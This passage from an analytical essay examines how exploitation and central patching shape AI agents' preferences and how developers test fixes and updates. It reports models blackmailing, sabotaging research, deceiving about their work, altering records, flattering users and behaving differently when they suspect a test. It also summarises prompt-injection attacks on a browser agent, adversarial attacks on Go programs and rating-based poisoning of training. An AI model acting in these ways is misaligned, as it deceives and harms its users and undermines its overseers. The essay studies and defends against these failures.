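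Selection among candidates may also work better than selection in the market. Alchian doubted that companies could find the best course by trial and error, because they need to compare the result of each trial with the alternatives, and a changing market makes that impossible. If A's losses fall after it installs a new alarm, the alarm may have worked or the traders may have moved on. Before release, though, A can run all five candidates against the same simulated trader and compare their losses. It can do this in days, without any restaurant losing money.

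Hammond and colleagues likewise treat selection as happening both in training and through the choices of those who deploy and use agents. AI Impacts also allows for pressure that passes through an agent's creators. So central patching does not abolish selection on agents' traits.

#### How much pressure gets through

The reply assumes that the developer chooses candidates for their coherence, or for something closely related to it. In practice a developer has to consider accuracy, speed, cost and user ratings as well. We can estimate what this does to the result. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates whose coherence scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and releases the one with the best overall rating. If the correlation between rating and coherence is r, the expected gain in coherence over the average candidate is

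expected gain = 1.54 × r × σ

where 1.54 is the number of standard deviations by which the best of ten normally exceeds the average. With σ = 0.05, choosing purely for coherence (r = 1) would raise the score by 0.077 on average. If r is 0.2, the gain is only 0.015. If r is zero, the developer can choose among candidates forever without making its agents any more coherent, except by accident. And if r is negative, perhaps because users prefer an agent that agrees to everything, coherence will fall.

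Exploitation puts pressure on the agents to the extent that it raises r. A filter can prevent this by removing the traders from the agent's environment. If the developer tests every candidate with the filter on, the circular candidates lose no more to the simulated trader than the others do, so the test no longer distinguishes them. Lewontin reports a similar effect in RNA molecules that copy themselves in a test tube. With an inhibiting chemical present, a resistant type doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the resistant type had no advantage.

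The variation σ matters just as much. If ten candidates from one training method all have the same circular preference, no test can select against it. The developer would have to notice the preference and change the method, which depends more on the developer's update process than on the choice among candidates.

### Telling transmission from redirection

If exploitation leads a developer to make its agents more coherent, the developer transmits the pressure to them. If it changes something else instead, such as its alarms, its filters or how fast it patches, it redirects the pressure. A developer can do both, so it is useful to ask how much it does of each.

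The most direct evidence would be the developer's records of the candidates it considered for each release. We could compare the coherence of chosen and rejected candidates before and after a costly money pump. If the developer transmits the pressure to its agents, the gap should widen after the losses. If the gap stays the same while the patch delay falls from three days to one, the developer has redirected the pressure to its update process.

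Outsiders rarely have such records, but they can compare developers. If money pumps hit only some developers, coherence should rise more at those developers than at the others. The comparison group is needed because models can become more coherent for other reasons, as Tak and colleagues found when they let models reason before answering. Suppose scores rise by 0.06 at the exploited developers and by 0.05 at the others. Then exploitation accounts for at most about 0.01 of the increase, and a study without the comparison group would have overstated its effect sixfold. Even this comparison would be weak with only three main developers. Comparing the many companies that build their own agents on the same few models would be better.

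A third kind of evidence is how later versions score after a filter has stopped the losses. If the developer was selecting for coherence only because of the losses, it should stop doing so, and later versions tested with the filter off should score no better than the version that traders exploited. If scores keep rising faster than those of agents from developers that traders left alone, the developer has probably made coherence one of its own criteria for release.

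Redirection seems the better guess for most agents in use today. The documented attacks are mainly prompt injections, which a perfectly coherent agent could also fall for, so the losses give developers little reason to select for coherence. They have much more reason to select for resistance to planted instructions, and exploitation may well be transmitting pressure on that trait. The balance could change if agents started trading heavily with each other and money pumps became a common source of loss.

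## Judging whether a fix makes the agent more coherent

Exploitation makes agents more coherent only if the developer's fix changes their preferences. Most ways to stop the fruit trader leave the agents' circular preferences unchanged.

Blocking the trader's account is the quickest fix. But the copies would still make the same circle of trades with anyone else, so another trader, or the same one under a new name, can start again at once.

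The developer could instead limit trading. If each copy can make only one swap a day, the trader's income falls from about 50 cents a day per copy to one cent. A million copies would still bring in $10,000 a day, so if the exploit cost $500,000 to develop, the trader would recover that in 50 days.

A third option is a rule that makes copies refuse any fruit they have already held. A copy that starts with an apple pays a cent to swap it for a quince and another cent to swap the quince for a pear, then refuses the apple. The loss stops at two fees, and the trader collects only $20,000 from the whole fleet. But the copy would have paid a third cent to swap the pear for the apple, so by its own preferences it is worse off than after one full lap. The rule helps only because it prevents later laps.

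The rule is also easy to weaken. In a circle of ten fruits, a copy would pay nine fees before it refused a trade. A restaurant may also want apples again next week, and if the developer clears the records every week to allow this, the trader can collect the fees again each week.

The developer could also retrain the model on records of the trader's swaps. The model might learn only to reject offers worded like the trader's, which would work much like a filter. Or it might reverse any one of its three preferences, which would break the circle. If it comes to prefer apples to quinces, its ranking becomes apple, pear, quince. If it comes to prefer pears to apples, the ranking becomes pear, quince, apple. Both rankings are coherent, but at most one is what a given restaurant wants. Other circles may remain. Twenty fruits form 1,140 sets of three, and if the model's preference within each pair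 were random, about a quarter of those sets would be circular.

Finally, the developer could train for consistency in general, by rewarding choices among many goods that fit a single ranking. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains for a different kind of consistency, in which a model answers a manipulative version of a prompt as it would answer the plain version. The fruit buyer might already pass that test, since it may choose a quince over an apple however the trader words the offer. Removing its circular preferences takes training that compares its choices with each other.

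| Fix | Effect on the trader | Are the preferences still circular? |
|---|---|---|
| Block the account | Stops this trader only | Yes |
| Allow one swap a day | Cuts income to one cent a day per copy | Yes |
| Refuse fruit already held | Stops the cycle after two fees | Yes |
| Retrain on the recorded swaps | Stops similar swaps | Perhaps |
| Retrain for a single ranking of many goods | Stops any cycle that the training reaches | Probably not |

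### Safe from money pumps but not coherent

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that an agent no trader can pump need not maximize expected utility. If he is right, a fix can stop every trader from pumping an agent without making it an expected utility maximizer.

Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as proof that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found none that proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. It doesn't concern losses or exploitation. The complete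 class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one violates completeness.

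A gap can expose an agent to a money pump. Imagine a different fruit buyer that prefers fresh apples to bruised ones but has a gap between pears and either kind of apple. It starts with fresh apples, and a trader offers to swap them for pears. The buyer might accept, since it doesn't prefer the apples. The trader then offers bruised apples for the pears, and the buyer might accept again. It now has bruised apples when it could have kept the fresh ones.

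But the buyer's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can follow the Caprice Rule, under which an agent that has turned down an option never chooses anything it likes less than that option. Having given up fresh apples, the buyer refuses the bruised ones and keeps the pears. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer bruised apples to pears.

Thornley proves that this holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose an agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. It likes B less than A, so the rule forbids B and requires C. Choosing C would go against its preferences only if it liked C less than B. But then, by transitivity, it would also like C less than A. Both options would be worse than A, and an agent that looked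 ahead would not have turned down A.

An agent that follows the rule is therefore safe from every money pump that relies on gaps, although no utility function represents its preferences.

The proof doesn't cover the original fruit buyer, because its strict preferences are circular. The rule would still work well as a filter on swaps. A copy would trade its apple for a quince and then refuse the pear, because it has given up an apple and likes apples more than pears. It would pay one fee instead of two and end up with a fruit it prefers to the apple. But the filter would override its preference for the pear over the quince. The filter also needs a record of past offers, which a copy without memory doesn't have.

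#### Replies to Thornley

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend all four conditions. He holds that only the options an agent can still reach affect whether its choice is rational. On this view, once the fresh apples are gone, they can't make it irrational to swap pears for bruised apples, so the mistake must have been the first swap. Gustafsson uses this reasoning to build a pump in which incomplete preferences force the agent to lose.

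Thornley replies that Gustafsson's principle is about what rationality requires, whereas the AI safety argument depends on a prediction of what advanced agents will do. If an agent takes past options into account, the money pump fails. This reply seems sufficient for a developer, because a filter with a log of past offers stops the losses whether or not following the filter is rational.

Another objection came from a reader who thought hardly anyone believed the claim Thornley was attacking in the post, because a very powerful AI could depart from expected utility in some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley replied that the post's target was the weaker claim that every agent not maximizing expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The reader also asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences,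 which the post doesn't give. This seems the better objection, because Thornley shows that such agents could avoid exploitation but not that training is likely to produce them.

The Caprice Rule also makes fixes harder to judge. A buyer that has swapped fresh apples for pears will then refuse to swap the pears for bruised apples, just as it would if it preferred pears. An observer who saw only those trades could easily mistake the gap for a preference. To find the gap, the observer would have to offer the same choice to copies with different trading histories or none.

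### Patching Go programs

How well retraining on a known exploit works is easier to measure in the board game Go, where every game has a winner. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Four of the five researchers had earlier helped to train an attacker that beat the 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games. This attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. These attacks are called cyclic because of the ring, and the name has nothing to do with circular preferences.

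Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations. The number of *visits* is roughly how many positions it examines in this search. With 64 visits, it already plays better than any human.

KataGo's developer responded to the attack by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions like those the attacker created. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defense had used, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also trained an attacker that won 91% of games at 512 visits with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

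Tseng and colleagues next tried nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The final program could beat all the attackers it had trained against. They then trained a new attacker using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program. This attacker won 81% of games when the program searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The attacker from the ninth round, which had much more training, still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

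A different design didn't solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it lost 78% of games to a cyclic attacker.

These experiments measure robustness, not the coherence of preferences. KataGo always prefers winning to losing. It loses because it misjudges whether a ring of stones is safe, and an agent with perfectly coherent preferences could make the same mistake. But the results show that retraining can remove every known exploit without fixing the underlying weakness.

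In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed looking for ways to generate many attacks with less computing power. They also suggested training KataGo against more varied opponents and updating it while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

### Retraining language models

Developers of language models have since tried similar contests. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for the agent in its web browser, Atlas. The company trained a language model to write prompt injections. This attacker sends each draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI has an advantage over real attackers because outsiders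 can't see the agent's full reasoning. In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

OpenAI retrained the agent against the attacks that worked and gave the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's instructions and other safeguards. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after the retraining, and OpenAI thinks prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The training teaches the agent to ignore planted instructions, which should make it serve its user better. It probably does little to make the agent's unrelated preferences consistent, such as how it ranks fruit.

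In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far the effects of retraining spread beyond the cases used in training. They tested models in fictional scenarios where they could achieve their goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar scenarios reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for that behavior, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

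Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations were much less like the test, but 3 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of a word) improved the model's test results as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. They also improved its results on a separate audit for other kinds of misbehavior, which the test-like training had not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader training.

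These experiments concern ethics rather than transitivity, and they used older models, but a developer who retrains the fruit buyer on the trader's swaps faces the same danger. The agent may pass every test that resembles those swaps and still have other circular preferences, and the developer will have lost a useful way to detect them.

The effect of retraining can also depend on what a model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, and then on examples of good behavior. They found that two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents were different. So the same patch might give one fruit buyer a consistent ranking and teach another only to avoid a certain kind of trader.

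### The changes after Project Vend

A developer can also improve an exploited agent without retraining it. In 2025, Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, employees talked the agent into giving them discounts and free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. The agent announced a plan to eliminate discount codes but was offering them again within days.

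In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to newer models and gave the agent better instructions and tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The agent also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic did not train a model to be a shopkeeper or add defenses against manipulation. Even so, the shop's money-losing weeks largely disappeared.

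Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to control the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, and free items fell by half. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item. It also approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. If Anthropic had counted only discounts, this fix would have looked much better than it was. Anthropic suspects that the generosity comes from training models to be helpful, which none of the changes to the shop addressed directly.

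Some of the improvement may have come from the customers, who had tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. For example, the agents were ready to sign a contract to sell onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic also tested the shop, found their own ways to get free items. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), losses from the office and newsroom trials exceeded $1,000.

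### Are larger models more consistent anyway?

Models might also become more coherent without any exploitation. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest, the chance that a set of three outcomes formed such a circle was below 1%. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results.

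Critics dispute how much of this is real coherence. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has one underlying value plus random noise. Chawla and colleagues point out that such models attribute every apparent circular preference to noise. In their own tests, they found inconsistencies that this kind of noise couldn't explain.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

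| Model, from smallest to largest | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one. A model fails if any of the six steps between versions goes the wrong way, so the pass rates make the models look more erratic than they are. If every step had the same independent chance of going the right way, a pass rate of 74.3% would mean that about 95% of steps did, and 25.3% would mean about 80%. Neighboring versions are also more alike than two random outcomes, which makes mistakes more likely. The two studies' results therefore differ more on whether larger models are more consistent than on how consistent models are.

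A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and these rankings predicted further choices with 94% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. The tasks could reveal extra effort, because work done after a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons.

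None of this suggests that exploitation made larger models more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with scores on a test of general knowledge, which have no obvious connection to how often traders had cheated a model. Eighteen of their 23 models were open-weight, so the developers couldn't have patched all the copies centrally. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar values because they are trained on much the same text, though this explains why the models agree with each other better than it explains why each is consistent.

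Competition could still have contributed indirectly. If customers prefer capable models, and capable models tend to be more consistent, consistency will spread along with capability. But this could happen without anyone running a money pump.

### How to test a fix

Repeating the trader's original swaps shows only whether the known exploit still works, and KataGo would have passed a test like that after every round. A better test is to keep the patched agent fixed and train new attackers against it, leaving them free to use other fruits, longer circles of swaps, new accounts and different wording. Some should start without knowledge of the old exploit. Tseng and colleagues found KataGo's habit of giving away stones because they started one attacker from an early stage of training, before it had settled on attacks with rings.

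The developer should record how much each attacker spends before making a profit, because this is the new cost of an exploit. Suppose the original exploit cost $500,000 and one that works on the patched agent costs $40,000. To deter an attack on a million copies, the developer would then have to patch within about two hours instead of one day.

The developer should also test kinds of cases it left out of training. A model retrained on choices between fruits could be tested for circular preferences among cheeses, wines or delivery times. Once the developer trains on these cases, it needs new ones for testing. After Anthropic reported progress on its blackmail tests, a study on its Alignment Science Blog explored other simulated settings and found new failures, such as altering records and hiding a change to code.

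These tests can show that the losses have stopped, but not whether a filter stopped them or the agent's preferences changed. To find out, the developer has to turn off the filters and ask the agent what it prefers. Twenty fruits make 190 pairs, so asking about each pair ten times in each order takes 3,800 questions. Both orders are necessary because Buchanan and Foster found that an option's position can change how much a model values it. Each question should also go to a copy with no memory of the others, since the Caprice Rule could otherwise make gaps in the agent's preferences look like preferences.

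Prices provide another check. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares the difference between a model's valuations of two items with the compensation it directly requests for accepting one instead of the other. A buyer that values an apple at $1.00 and a pear at $0.80 should require 20 cents to accept the pear instead. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) counts a model's circular preferences and asks the model whether it would change them. The answer doesn't change the preferences, but it is some evidence of whether the model treats the circularity as a fault.

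The developer should give the version from before the patch the same tests as the patched version, with the same amount of time to reason. Otherwise, a developer who adds reasoning and a patch in one release could credit the patch with an improvement that came from the reasoning. Zhou and Ackerman found that stated preferences may not carry over to other behavior, so the developer should also offer the agent the same choices as actual trades.

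An agent that suspects it is being tested may choose more carefully than it would at work. Kutasov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so the models couldn't have read about them. Other developers can keep their test trades secret and make them look like ordinary orders. They can also analyze separately the runs in which the agent's written reasoning mentions a test. If the agent refuses circular trades in 99% of those runs but in only 90% of the others, 90% is the better estimate of how often it would refuse such trades from a real trader. Even that may be too high, because the agent might suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

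The developer can reduce this uncertainty by hiding a few test trades among the ordinary orders of deployed copies, with the restaurants' consent and a refund of any fees. If they accept trades that the same version refused in the laboratory, the laboratory result is a poor predictor of future losses.

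## Testing the update process for errors and attacks

A new version of the fruit buyer might stop trading in circles but occasionally order ten crates of apples when a restaurant asked for one. If restaurants installed the update themselves, the first few hundred would complain and the rest could wait. With central patching, a million copies may start over-ordering on the same morning. The same update process delivers both repairs and mistakes to every copy, so a developer has to test that process as well as each patch.

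### The steps of an update

An update that involves retraining usually goes through seven steps, and it can go wrong at any of them.

1. **Fault report.** Someone has to notice the fault and describe it correctly. A report can also be false. A supplier might report a rival's honest offers as an exploit in the hope that the developer will block them.
2. **Candidate change.** The developer drafts a filter, an instruction or a retrained version. Several changes often go into one release, and they may be harmless separately but harmful together.
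3. **Training signal.** Retraining needs a score that determines which answers to reinforce. If the score favors the wrong answers, training will too.
4. **Tests.** The developer runs the candidate on prepared cases, and experts try it by hand. Prepared cases only reveal faults that somebody thought to look for.
5. **Limited trial.** A small share of users get the new version. This can reveal faults that appear only in real use, provided that the developer measures the right thing.
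6. **Full release.** Every copy changes, perhaps within hours.
7. **Return to the old version.** This works only if the old version is still available and was sound, and it doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done.

A developer can test the whole update process by planting a harmless fault in a candidate version, without telling the testers, and recording which step stops it. The developer can also practice returning to the old version and time how long that takes.

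### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault got through testing.

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, together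 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. If ratings make up a share w of the total, the honest answer scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 7 + 2w, so training favors honesty as long as w is below 20%. If two changes each gave ratings 12% of the weight, either would be safe alone, but together they would raise w to 24%, and the flattering answer would score higher.

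The prepared tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the company's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing users of the new version with users of the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

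Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The company relied on the users' reactions and released the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a more specific warning. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy.

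In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, and he thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and the trial overrule the experts. He seems right about this case, but a vague sense that something is off will sometimes be mistaken, and blocking a security patch because of it would leave the agents exploitable. It would be better to find out what the experts noticed and write a test for it. That was feasible here, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

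The trial couldn't correct the training signal because both relied on users' approval. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

OpenAI began releasing the faulty GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored the reaction for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the old version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. The faulty version was therefore in full use for about two days before any repair and about four days before it was gone. About 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

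Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update, it went back to a release from late March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. Developers should therefore record which tests each version passed, and run any new test on an old version before going back to it.

### Did the promised changes work?

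After the failure, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if trial results are good;
- test for sycophancy before each release;
- give more weight to expert testers, and improve the prepared tests and trials;
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before release;
- check models more thoroughly against its published rules;
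- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The best evidence for the promise to block launches came in September 2026, when OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had improved in other ways but, according to the Wall Street Journal, had regressed on deception and on asking for permission. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the newspaper as saying the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar report in the New York Times. Before April 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches.

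OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using that score in training. Sycophancy scores on prepared conversations also fell, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it. In early trials, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These measurements might share weaknesses with the score used in training, but outside tests also found improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a Stanford team working with Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

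The record on catching mistakes before release is more mixed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The monitoring caught the fault only after it had reached users. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 and accidentally shortened a longer setting that users could choose, which it corrected 25 days later, on February 4. OpenAI also seems to be keeping the promise to list known limitations less consistently. A June 2025 entry on voice features lists limitations, but the entries for routine updates to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 in 2026 don't.

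### A faulty update that reached millions of machines

The security company CrowdStrike was already releasing software in stages when one of its updates caused a worldwide outage on July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike (2024) explains that new versions of its protective software went first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was a file that told the software what threats to look for, and these precautions didn't cover files of that kind.

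CrowdStrike relied on tests from March when it released the file, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The file caused a memory error that crashed more than eight million Windows machines in the 78 minutes it was live. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of those machines and waited as long, about 80,000 would have crashed.

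Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines. Calian (2024), a company that passed on CrowdStrike's advice to customers, warned that some machines might keep crashing before they could receive the good file. People had to repair those by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by July 29, ten days later. CrowdStrike has since added tests, deployment stages and acceptance checks for these files, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

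An AI agent's filters and instructions are the closest equivalent of CrowdStrike's threat files. They are quick to change and seem less risky than a new model, so a developer may send them to every copy without a trial. But a filter that misreads ordinary orders could stop a million restaurants from buying fruit. Even an urgent filter should run on a small share of copies for an hour before going to the rest.

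A developer can restore a hosted agent more easily than CrowdStrike could restore a crashed computer, because the agent runs on the developer's own servers. But restoring the old version won't undo the faulty version's apple purchases. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a settlement delay or a confirmation step can allow time for monitoring to stop an action that would otherwise be irreversible. If every fruit order took two hours to become final, the developer could roll back the update and cancel any orders that weren't yet final.

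### An attacker in the update channel

Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a random shock, but an attacker can choose the target and the timing. The hijacking of Notepad++, a popular free text editor, is an example. Underhill (2026), in *Notepad++ Update Servers Hijacked in Targeted Supply Chain Attack*, reports that attackers broke into the systems that hosted the editor's updates and sent malicious installers to selected users, without needing a flaw in the editor itself. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* (2026) estimates that this lasted roughly six months, and adds that some stolen credentials kept working after the first cleanup. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a government advisory from Western Australia, cites a report that attributes the campaign to a Chinese group called Lotus Blossom.

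CrowdStrike's mistake was obvious within minutes because machines crashed everywhere. The Notepad++ attackers avoided attention by leaving most users alone, so a check on a random sample of machines would probably have found nothing. To catch an attack like this, the developer of an AI agent would need to compare every running copy, including its instructions and filters, with the official release.

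Notepad++ responded by checking digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. According to ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats* (2026), version 8.9.2 checks the signatures on both the installer and the file that describes the update. This makes it much harder for someone who controls only the servers to substitute another program. But a signature shows who approved an update, not whether the update is good. If an attacker has influenced a model's training, the developer will sign the resulting model without knowing about the attack.

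### Manipulated ratings and training data

An outsider may be able to influence training without breaking into anything. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user can lastingly change what a model trained on user feedback knows and how it behaves, only by writing prompts and rating answers. A later version of the paper stresses that the changes affect the whole system and can include new factual claims. Central patching makes such an attack more valuable to an attacker, because one update carries the change to every copy.

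Honest users can also teach a model the wrong thing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on training a commercial chatbot, found several biases in user ratings. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and seldom rated a useful clarifying question. The team decided not to train directly on these ratings and uses them only as one of several scores for ranking possible answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude users tended to rate conversations favorably when the AI risked undermining their judgment or control. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so users may have liked something else about them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a clearer example of a user who praised a model for answering requests it should have refused.

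A fault can also spread through the data that a developer's own models produce. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward favored answers with creature words. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. But the habit spread to answers given without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's answers as training examples.

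OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins. Those mentions are harmless, but a tendency to make bad trades could pass from version to version in the same way. Returning to the old version wouldn't remove that tendency from the training data.

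A developer can check for such effects by training a small candidate model without the latest ratings and comparing it with one that includes them. If their behavior differs greatly in ways no one intended, the developer has reason to examine those ratings before release. The developer can also limit how much any single account contributes.

### How long should a trial last?

Trying a patch on some copies first limits the damage if the patch is bad, but leaves every other copy exposed to the exploit during the trial. Suppose traders are taking $0.50 a day from each of the million fruit buyers, and a patch is ready. The patch has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, which would cost each restaurant $20 a day and take two days to notice and reverse.

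If the developer releases the patch to everyone at once, the expected loss from a faulty patch is

0.05 × 1,000,000 × $20 × 2 = $2 million

The developer could instead try the patch on 10,000 copies for two days. The other 990,000 copies would lose $990,000 to the traders during the trial. If the trial always revealed the fault, the expected loss from a faulty patch would fall to $20,000. The total expected loss would be $1.01 million, so the trial would be worth the delay, even though it would take the developer further from the one-day patch that deters the traders.

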